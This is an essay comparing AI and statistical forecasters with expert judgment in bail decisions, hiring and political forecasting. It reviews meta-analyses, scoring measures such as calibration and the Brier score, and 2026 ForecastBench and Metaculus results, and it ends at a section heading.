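# When Institutions Should Defer to an AI Forecaster over Expert Judgment

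## What does it mean to defer to a forecaster, and how is a forecaster scored?

Public institutions act on predictions. Courts estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, child-welfare agencies estimate whether a child will come to harm, and ministries and intelligence services forecast what economies and foreign governments will do. Trained people used to make nearly all of these estimates in their heads, but machines now produce many of them. An AI forecaster is any machine system that outputs a probability for a future event, from a short points table to a system built on a large language model. An institution defers to a forecaster when it replaces its own probability with the forecaster's, or moves its own toward the forecaster's by a set amount.

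The comparison between people and formulas is much older than modern AI. Statistical prediction combines information by a fixed rule or a fitted model, while expert judgment combines it in the mind of a trained person or a panel. In 1996, the psychologists Grove and Meehl contrasted an equation or actuarial table with a conclusion that a clinician reaches "in the head", and the older literature calls the two methods mechanical and clinical. The methods differ in how they combine information, so a formula can include an expert's rating among its inputs. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

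### A risk score at a bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at the first hearing after an arrest either releases the arrested person on a promise to return or requires them to deposit money with the court first. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in which the judge also had a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some of these hearings. The PSA, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, is a risk score, a number computed from recorded facts about a person that estimates the chance of an outcome such as rearrest.

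The PSA assigns points for nine factors covering age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, missed court dates and earlier sentences to incarceration, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that trains courts to use the instrument. The totals convert to two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. Turning a score into a probability requires a record of how earlier defendants with the same score behaved. A public information sheet from Fresno County, California, lists an 89% success rate for a failure-to-appear score of 1, which means about 11 in 100 people with that score miss court. It lists an 85% success rate for a new-arrest score of 2.

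The PSA gives the judge a forecast but does not itself recommend release or detention, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. A local policy has to connect scores to orders, and its recommendation can differ sharply from what the scores suggest. Hassan Travis, a defendant in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), was charged with first-degree robbery. He had no convictions or missed court dates and scored 1 out of 6 on both scales, the most favourable forecast possible. The assessment still carried a recommendation against release, because New Jersey's framework attached one to every first-degree robbery charge regardless of the score. A judge who "followed the PSA" in that case would have been following a policy about charges rather than the forecast. APPR now urges courts to replace frameworks of this type with a matrix that is used only after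 a judge has found release appropriate.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes. Even a perfectly accurate score carries no information about how the same person would respond to an intervention. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if the judge releases them without bail. Cash bail might cut that chance to 10% for one and leave it unchanged, or even raise it, for the other. The case for bail would then differ between them even though their scores are the same. The judge must also weigh the harm of a needless detention against the harm of a crime that detention would have prevented, which is a value judgment.

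### Two kinds of AI forecaster

Most crime risk scores in use appear to rest on classical statistical techniques. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, identifies only one real-world use of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

A language-model forecaster takes a question in ordinary words, searches for evidence and produces a probability. In July 2026 the top system on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, came from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses the reasoning and produces the final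 probability. Some of the test questions come from prediction markets, and a computer generates the others from public data on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, concluded that the best systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters, people with a record of forecasting unusually well in tournaments.

It would be a mistake to apply that result to bail hearings, or to judge language models by the middling record of bail scores. A search can find public information about the events on ForecastBench, but not about most defendants in a county jail. A points table also applies the same rule to everyone until someone revises it, so a court can check it against thousands of past cases. But Cassi changed its system between January and July 2026, so part of its record comes from earlier versions.

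Researchers have tested language models directly on defendants. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave GPT-4o and two other models descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Florida. The models predicted reoffending too often and were no more accurate than lay people or COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with either the PSA or a language model made the classification of defendants worse. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these results cannot show how a current one would do. To find out, an institution would have to run the test again on its own kind of case.

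### Degrees of deference

Suppose an official privately puts the chance of some event at 30% and the forecaster puts it at 60%. The official can ignore the forecast and stay at 30%.

An official who treats the forecast as advice may settle on a figure between their own estimate and the forecast, or outside that range. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate as a share of the distance to the recommendation. An official who moves from 30% to 42% after seeing a forecast of 60% has given it a weight of 0.4. In an experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Taking advice is not deference in the strict sense, because the official chooses the weight each time and can always choose zero.

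Averaging by formula fixes the weight of each estimate in advance. With equal weights, the official must report 45%, even if tempted to stay near 30%. This works only for probabilities, because nobody can average a recommendation to release with a wish to detain.

The next degree makes the forecast, or the recommendation attached to it, the default. An official who overrides the default, meaning departs from it in a particular case, must give reasons. New Jersey's bail statute works this way, requiring judges to explain why they did not follow a recommendation. The strength of a default depends on its wording. New Jersey's court rules once allowed a recommendation against release to justify detention on its own. The New Jersey Supreme Court rewrote that rule when it decided the Travis and Mercedes appeals. A recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by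 itself, unless the charge is murder or carries a life sentence. Slobogin (2023), a law professor who favours risk assessment, would make the default stronger by normally requiring judges to endorse the tool's result.

Under binding use, no one can override the forecast. Early transfer out of American federal prisons comes close to this. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *First Step Act Time Credits* (2022), prisoners earn credits by taking part in recommended programmes. Those rated minimum or low risk by PATTERN, the prison system's risk score, can use the credits to leave early. Those rated medium or high risk need the warden's approval. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the warden must first find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower the risk, and is unlikely to reoffend.

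The argument for the stronger degrees of deference rests on track records. If a forecaster is reliably more accurate than its user, the user should expect to lose accuracy by mixing their own evidence back in. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out this argument but rejects its conclusion, because the forecaster may have missed something the user knows, and users may assume that an opaque system with a good record has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves when a question exceeds their expertise, but many AI systems give no such warning. Lange would therefore treat the output as a weighty reason alongside the user's own. The user should not defer when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that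 the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is close to a default with reasons, because Lange has the user defer whenever none of the four conditions holds. The last condition is the difficult one, because officials nearly always know some fact that is missing from the model. Researchers call a rare, decisive fact of this sort a broken-leg cue, after the example of a model that predicts someone will go to the cinema tonight without knowing that the person has just broken a leg. Much of the disagreement about overrides is over whether officials can tell a decisive fact from a merely vivid one, which is an empirical question.

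### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

All of this requires a way to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. The most obvious measure, the share of predictions that are correct, is misleading when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each person in a group a 20% risk of an event, about a fifth of the group will have it. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) writes this as P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r for every value r the forecaster uses, where Y = 1 means the event happened. AUC measures ranking ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen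 case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². This is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The first term comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can remove it.

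An invented example with 100 defendants, 20 of whom will be arrested again, shows how the measures differ. The first forecaster gives every defendant the base rate of 20%. The second splits them into two groups of 50. It gives 10% to the group in which 5 people will be arrested again and 30% to the group in which 15 will be. The third finds the same two groups but gives them 30% and 70%.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
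|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | Yes | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 10% and 30% | Yes | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 30% and 70% | No | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one defendant from another. The third forecaster ranks people exactly as well as the second, but a judge who took its 70% at face value would be badly misled, and its Brier score is no better than that of a forecaster who says 50% for everyone. The second forecaster is fairly realistic, with an AUC within the range of 0.64 to 0.73 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite for six pretrial instruments. It separates people into two groups, one with three times the risk of the other, but 35 of the 50 people in the higher-risk group will have no new arrest.

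A judge reading a percentage needs calibration above all, but the same review notes that very few validation studies report it. Calibration is also specific to a population, so a score that is accurate in one county may be too high or too low in the next. Newer methods still have this problem. In simulations where every patient's true risk was known, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) found that the newest pretrained models for tables of data did not produce calibrated risks with less data than an established form of regression. The paper advises recalibrating on at least 500 local patients when the population differs or the original sample was small.

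Brier scores need care too, because they depend on how hard the questions are. If only 5% of cases have the outcome, a forecaster who always predicts 5% scores below 0.05 without any skill. Comparing forecasters therefore requires either the same questions or a correction for difficulty. ForecastBench corrects for difficulty and reports an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains.

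None of these measures can show that a model is predicting the wrong thing. Suppose that half the children in one type of family would come to harm if an agency did nothing, and that the agency's services cut this to a fifth. A model trained on the agency's records will learn to predict a 20% risk for these children. It will look well calibrated but rate the children whom the services protect as low risk. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. The remedy is to train on cases in which the agency did not step in, which works if the records contain everything that drove the agency's choices and if the agency left some similar cases alone.

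Language models that write risk models for analysts often miss the problem. Zhang and Coston tested several on the child-welfare task. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the first six models handled the problem, and five newer ones handled it in 23% of responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate was 99% to 100%.

### Three questions about any forecaster

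Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research on courts by three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. Each question needs its own answer, because a tool can have real predictive power and still do worse than an experienced judge, and even one that predicts better than the judge may change nothing if the judge disregards it.

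In the review's notation, the machine's prediction depends on X, the recorded facts. A judge's prediction depends on X, on facts outside the record (the review's examples include remorse and a gang tattoo), and on noise such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. The judge can therefore predict better than the machine by using the unrecorded facts well, or worse because of the noise, and which effect is larger may differ between courtrooms.

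Each question also needs different evidence. For the first, researchers can compare scores with recorded outcomes, using the measures above. Selective labels complicate the second, because a court learns whether someone would reoffend on release only if it releases them. Judges also pursue aims besides prediction, such as deterrence, so researchers cannot infer a judge's probability estimate from a decision to detain. The third requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool, ideally in a trial like Dane County's, which randomly selected the hearings that came with a score.

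## What have seventy years of comparisons between formulas and experts found?

The oldest known comparison of a formula with expert judgment is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person that experts thought relevant, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted the favourable and unfavourable ones. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the parolees would do. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every case.

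By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl took the comparisons that the literature offered, without the formal inclusion rules of a modern review. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. (Meehl originally credited the experts with one win, but that study had inflated its statistics and should have counted as a tie.)

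Many of the experts in these studies had much more information than the formulas. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest inventories, more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades roughly as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

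A 1941 study by Wittman compared how well a scale and a hospital's psychiatrists predicted the outcome of electroshock therapy for people with schizophrenia. The scale combined 30 ratings, using weights based on earlier research rather than fitted to the patients' data. It predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatrists did so for about 45%. Many of the ratings were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form every day, so the scale replaced human judgment only in combining them.

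### From counting studies to measuring the gap

In a 1966 review of 45 studies, Jack Sawyer distinguished between how information was collected and how it was combined. Earlier writers had asked whether clinicians or formulas predict better, without separating these two steps. Sawyer classified each study by both and found that combining information by rule did at least as well as combining it by judgment, however the information had been collected. He concluded that clinicians might contribute most by recording their judgments in a standard form for a formula to combine.

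Grove, Zald and colleagues applied stricter selection rules in their 2000 meta-analysis. They searched for English-language studies since the 1920s on predicting human behaviour or health. They kept a study only if both methods made predictions about the same people and the formula had no information that the experts lacked. They also dropped comparisons in which the experts could pass on difficult cases while the formula had to predict for everyone. This left 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy.

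Formulas had an average advantage of about 10%, but they clearly beat experts in fewer than half of the studies. The researchers counted a win as clear only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Grove and Meehl report that, by this standard, formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8 and the other 64 were roughly ties. Across the full paper's analyses, formulas were clearly ahead in 33 to 47% of studies and experts in 6 to 16%. The eight expert wins did not cluster in any field or profession. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the extra information that many of the experts had.

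In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, drawn from a search of 56 years of research. In the studies that met their strictest standards, statistical prediction was 13% more accurate than the practitioners' judgment. The advantage was larger for violent or criminal behaviour, at 17%, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. It was smaller when the practitioners knew how common the outcome was. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* that Ægisdóttir's team called the evidence for formulas "not overwhelming" and asked both sides for more temperance.

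Most of this research came from clinics, so employers and universities could argue that their own decisions were different. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) examined that argument using 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study had to compare a formula with experts on the same outcome, using information as similar as possible. The team left out formulas whose designers had picked the inputs after seeing which ones worked, because such formulas look more accurate on old data than they will be on new applicants.

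The results are correlations between the prediction and what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas account for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and experts' predictions account for about 8%. These shares are the squares of the correlations between predicted and actual performance. The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations well, and many had more information than the formula used.

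The experts had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students whose achievement faculty members predicted unusually well. However, some of the formulas had an unfair advantage, because an equation fits the cases used to build it better than it fits later ones. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared on two of the five outcomes, although the experts did not move ahead on either.

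### Why a fixed rule does better

It is not obvious why a person with the same facts as an equation, and often more of them, should do worse. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model offers a way to find where the accuracy goes. Researchers fit one equation that predicts the outcome from the available facts, or cues, and another that predicts the judge's estimates from the same cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, set out the resulting formula for a judge's accuracy:

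r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the outcomes. Re is the accuracy of the best linear equation, so it is low when the cues carry little information. G measures how well the judge's usual weighting of the cues agrees with the best weighting. Rs measures consistency, and equals 1 only if the judge applies the same weights to every case. C measures any useful knowledge that the two linear equations miss, such as knowing that two symptoms matter only when they occur together.

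Suppose that Re is 0.6, G is 0.8, Rs is 0.7 and C is zero (invented figures). The best equation then has an accuracy of 0.60. A judge's imperfect weights would reduce this to 0.48 even if the judge applied them with perfect consistency. The judge's inconsistency reduces it further, to 0.34.

Inconsistency can reflect insight, as when an interviewer gives one applicant's work history more weight than another's because she has noticed something real. In the equation, such insight would raise C. With the figures above, C would need to be about 0.25 for the judge's insights to make up for the inconsistency. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average of 0.08 from earlier research, which would raise the judge's accuracy only from 0.34 to 0.38. Experts sometimes have reasons for departing from their own rules, but this evidence suggests that most of the departures are noise.

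If experts are less accurate partly because they judge inconsistently, a model of an expert should beat the expert. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each psychologist's judgments without using the correct diagnoses, so the equation could only imitate the psychologist, including any mistakes. On average, the equations' predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the true diagnosis, against 0.28 for the psychologists' judgments. Each equation weighted the test scores as the psychologist typically did, but applied those weights the same way to every patient.

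The gain in Goldberg's study was small, as is typical. Earlier meta-analyses found only a slight average improvement from replacing judges with models of themselves, and the results varied widely. Kaufmann's team analysed 31 lens model studies and found a greater improvement after correcting for measurement error and other design flaws. A model of the judge also reproduces the judge's poor weights, so an institution with good outcome data can usually do better by fitting the equation to the outcomes.

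Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the weights often matter little. An equal-weight model puts every cue on the same scale, makes sure each points in the right direction, and adds them up. If two uncorrelated cues have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with the outcome, the best weighting gives a combined correlation of about 0.45, and equal weights give 0.42. Giving the weaker cue double weight still gives 0.36. Getting a cue's direction wrong is more serious. Subtracting the weaker cue instead of adding it, with equal weights, lowers the correlation to 0.14.

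Equal weights have a further advantage when data are scarce, because they don't have to be estimated. An equation fitted to a few dozen cases will partly fit chance patterns in those cases. Eight of the 25 samples in Kuncel's meta-analysis used equal weights, and the formula beat the experts in all eight. But Grove and Meehl report that fitted linear equations did best across their 136 studies and that simple sums of raw scores did less well.

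Experts need feedback to improve their weights with experience, and many never receive it. A doctor may not find out whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient does not return or goes to a different clinic. Managers seldom learn how accurate their judgments were, and a parole board cannot see how the people it kept in prison would have behaved outside. Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies that gave judges continuing feedback because they thought such conditions were unlike ordinary work. A statistician can collect thousands of outcomes and fit the weights to all of them at once.

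### Political experts against simple extrapolation

Most of these studies concerned repeated decisions about individuals, where the same cues are available each time. Governments also need forecasts of wars, elections and economic change, where the relevant facts are harder to list. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Over nearly two decades they gave tens of thousands of probabilities, typically by dividing 100% among three possibilities, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

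Tetlock compared experts' political forecasts with rules that required no understanding of politics. One rule gave every possible outcome the same chance. Others used the historical frequency of each kind of outcome, or assumed that a country's recent trend would continue. The experts did not clearly outperform the simple extrapolation rules in any area, and formal statistical models of the trends did better than both. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who relied on one big theory, but even they did not clearly outperform extrapolation.

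The explanation differs somewhat from the clinical one. Political conditions usually persist, and the experts tended to give too much probability to change. An extrapolation rule assumes that existing patterns will continue, so it avoids that error but cannot anticipate a turning point, which may be the event a ministry most wants to know about. A rule can score better on average and still be of little use for that purpose. Tetlock's experts were chosen for their profession, not for a record of accuracy, so the study doesn't show how well the best human forecasters can do.

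### Were the comparisons fair to experts?

In the 136 studies, neither years of experience nor professional training made much difference to how people fared against formulas. This counts against an objection long held by defenders of expert judgment, who suspect that the studies used weak experts. An earlier lens model meta-analysis even found that greater expertise went with lower accuracy, but it did not separate easy fields from hard ones, and Kaufmann's team treats the finding with caution. The objection is stronger if "expert" means someone with a proven record. A licence or a senior post does not show that a person forecasts well, and these reviews compared formulas with ordinary holders of such posts, not with the most accurate people in each field.

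In most studies in Grove's meta-analysis the expert had more data than the formula, and in none did the formula have more, so the complaint that researchers denied experts their usual information does not fit the record well. Additional information did not reliably help experts either. According to Viljoen and colleagues' account of Grove's results, clinicians fell further behind formulas when they had interview data. Face-to-face impressions may receive too much weight because they are vivid. Kuncel and colleagues likewise suggest that assessors may respond to aspects of a candidate's personality or demeanour that are unrelated to later performance, but they call for more research.

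The tasks in these reviews may have favoured formulas. Each study needed a measurable outcome and enough similar cases to score both methods, which ruled out one-off decisions and those whose success nobody can define. The legal scholar Sonja Starr has objected that the great majority of the studies come from settings far from criminal sentencing, such as medical diagnosis and business failure. The range of subjects partly answers these concerns, because formulas did well across very different fields and the cases where experts won formed no pattern. That makes it reasonable to expect formulas to do well in a new field, but it does not replace testing them there.

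In medicine, the few direct comparisons of diagnostic prediction rules with doctors' judgment seldom favour the rules. Much of the difference seems to come from where each method sets the threshold between sick and well. A method that classifies fewer people as healthy will miss fewer cases of disease but send more healthy people for further tests. Neither method is simply more accurate, and the choice between them depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

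The age and quality of the studies are a more serious weakness, at least for predictions of violence and other offending. Viljoen and colleagues examined nine earlier reviews of such predictions and the 46 original studies of expert judgment behind them. Almost two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had a high risk of bias. Only 12 compared experts with a risk assessment tool on the same group of people. In 19 studies, researchers inferred predictions from legal decisions instead of asking experts for them. For example, they assumed that an assessor who recommended releasing someone thought the person was low risk, but the recommendation may just as well have reflected a view about fairness or a shortage of beds.

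The conditions were also unequal, in ways that would tend to favor the formulas. In all the studies with structured ratings, researchers made the ratings for research, while most of the expert judgments came from professionals doing their ordinary jobs. A busy prison officer may fill in the same form less carefully than a researcher. And of ten studies that compared experts with a statistical model, nine generally used a model that nobody had tested on a new sample.

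Better comparisons have nevertheless supported the same conclusion. The preregistered meta-analysis *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* pooled 169 results, covering 45,673 judgments of risk, from 31 studies that compared the two directly. The tools' total scores predicted both violent offending and any offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The older studies' conclusion therefore appears to have been broadly right, although the studies were poor evidence for it. Separate evidence addresses whether the same holds for judges with modern court risk scores.

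The formulas' average advantage of 10 to 13%, with ties in nearly half the studies, doesn't show that expert judgment is worthless, but it can matter a great deal over thousands of decisions. Kuncel's team calculated the effect for an employer that hires 30% of its applicants. Combining the information about applicants by judgment instead of by formula loses about a quarter of the increase in the proportion of acceptable hires that selection methods can provide.

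Grove and Meehl would count a tie in accuracy as a win for the formula, because a formula usually costs less. This makes sense for sorting job applications. It is less persuasive where people have a claim to a hearing before an official, because saving money doesn't satisfy that claim. If accuracy is tied in such a case, the institution has to choose between the formula and the official on other grounds.

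### Combining information and finding it

The evidence for formulas is strongest when an institution has the same few facts about many similar cases and can check the outcomes. In that situation it should normally combine the facts by rule, and the rule can be simple. In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsy slides, rated individual features of the tissue and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but an equation that combined their ratings of the separate features did.

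People also did much of the work of building the formulas. Burgess's 21 factors came from expert opinion, and Wittman chose both the ratings and their weights. Kuncel and colleagues recommend that organisations with too few cases to fit an equation take weights from published research or from the pooled judgment of several experts, then apply the same weights to everyone. Experts then contribute their knowledge once, when they design the rule, instead of in each case.

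The studies are much less informative about the search for new facts, because they give both methods a file and compare how well each uses it. An investigator who phones a former employer, or an analyst who suspects that an official figure is false, changes the information in that file. Judges in a typical lens model study have little opportunity to do such work, so the low average for C does not show that it is worthless. The average is also weak evidence about broken-leg cues, which are rare by definition and may never appear in a sample of a few hundred cases.

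Changing circumstances raise a similar problem. Kuncel's team responds to the argument that experts can adapt when a job changes but an equation cannot. They say that the main dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades, and that a linear rule keeps most of its accuracy unless a cue reverses direction, which they say the literature has never recorded. This is a good answer for personnel selection, but it is less reassuring for a foreign ministry, because a revolution or a new alliance can reverse the meaning of a signal overnight. Someone has to notice the change, even if a revised formula then combines the signals.

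Language-model forecasters differ from the classic formulas because they find information as well as combine it. They may also give different probabilities when someone rewords the question or when a search returns different articles, so they may lack the consistency that gave the formulas much of their advantage. Researchers therefore have to measure the models' accuracy directly, against people who can also search.

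## How do AI forecasters now compare with the best human forecasters?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on public tests comparing the two. Those humans are much harder to match than the experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock later ran the forecasting tournaments that identified the superforecasters, and the company Good Judgment now sells forecasts from a team of them to governments and businesses.

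### From a question to a probability

Most language-model forecasters consist of an ordinary model, such as GPT or Claude, and a program that guides it through steps like those in Cassi AI's system. The program often begins by splitting the question into smaller ones. If a ministry asks whether a neighbouring country will hold its election on time, the smaller questions might be whether the law fixes the date, whether officials have started printing ballots, and how often the country has postponed elections before.

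The system then searches for answers to these questions. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots, and GreeneiBot2 won the one held in early 2026. According to its maker's description in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, it runs several news and research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Speed is a large advantage at this stage. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates needing a week to do research that a model can do in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one tournament question.

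Next, the system makes several forecasts. Metaculus, for example, prompts its own simple bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly, which guards against the main error Tetlock's experts made. Each bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combined forecast, so a single odd answer has less effect.

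Some systems add a step to reconcile the forecasts. In the AIA Forecaster, built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, a supervisor model examines disagreements between several forecasting models (Flahavan, *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*). If one model gives 30% and another 60%, a plain average is 45%. A supervisor might find that the first model missed a recent court ruling and move the forecast close to 60%.

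The AIA Forecaster's last step is a statistical correction for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. One way to make this correction is to convert the probability to odds and raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, while 50% stays the same. The developer has to choose the power using past questions with known answers, because too high a power would make the forecasts too extreme.

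It isn't clear how much each step contributes. Metaculus compared eight models with versions that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. Changing the search service made no clear difference. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, so the program around the model seems to have become more important.

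AI forecasting is fast and cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the forecasts were good.

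### ForecastBench in July 2026

ForecastBench compares systems on questions whose answers will be known sooner. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, which a computer generates from public data, and 250 "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before.

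In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from three organisations were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system it calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

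A real difference can go undetected when the data are noisy, so these p-values do not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. Cassi's system had also passed the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first named system to do so.

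### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison in its FutureEval series. It selects ten Pro Forecasters from users who have excellent records on the site and explain their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026 they answered 99 questions, on subjects ranging from Tesla's deliveries to American petrol prices. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered the same questions in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

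Metaculus chose the ten bots for their results on other questions in the same tournament, so luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot its place. It then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results of all six comparisons.

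| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20.03 if they assigned the correct answer a probability of 49% every time the professionals assigned it 60%. A score of −1.25 corresponds to 59.3%, and −0.26 to 59.8%. The bots fell further behind during the first half of 2025, then closed nearly the whole gap within a year.

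The spring result is stronger evidence of near-equality than a high p-value alone, because its 95% confidence interval runs only from −4.87 to 2.37. That range corresponds to the bots giving between 57% and 61% where the professionals gave 60%. The data are consistent with a small advantage on either side, but not with one as large as in 2025. In summer the p-value was 0.935, and the change since spring was not statistically significant.

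Professionals kept more of an advantage over bots individually than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. In summer only four did, although professionals still took six of the top ten places. Their discussions may explain why the individual advantage was larger. A professional who has read nine colleagues' forecasts already has much of the benefit of a team, while a bot gets that benefit only when Metaculus combines its forecasts with those of other bots.

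Combining bots helps only if they are good. In Metaculus's spring data, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An institution that averages every system it can buy may therefore do worse than one that first tests them and keeps the best few.

### The Metaculus Cup

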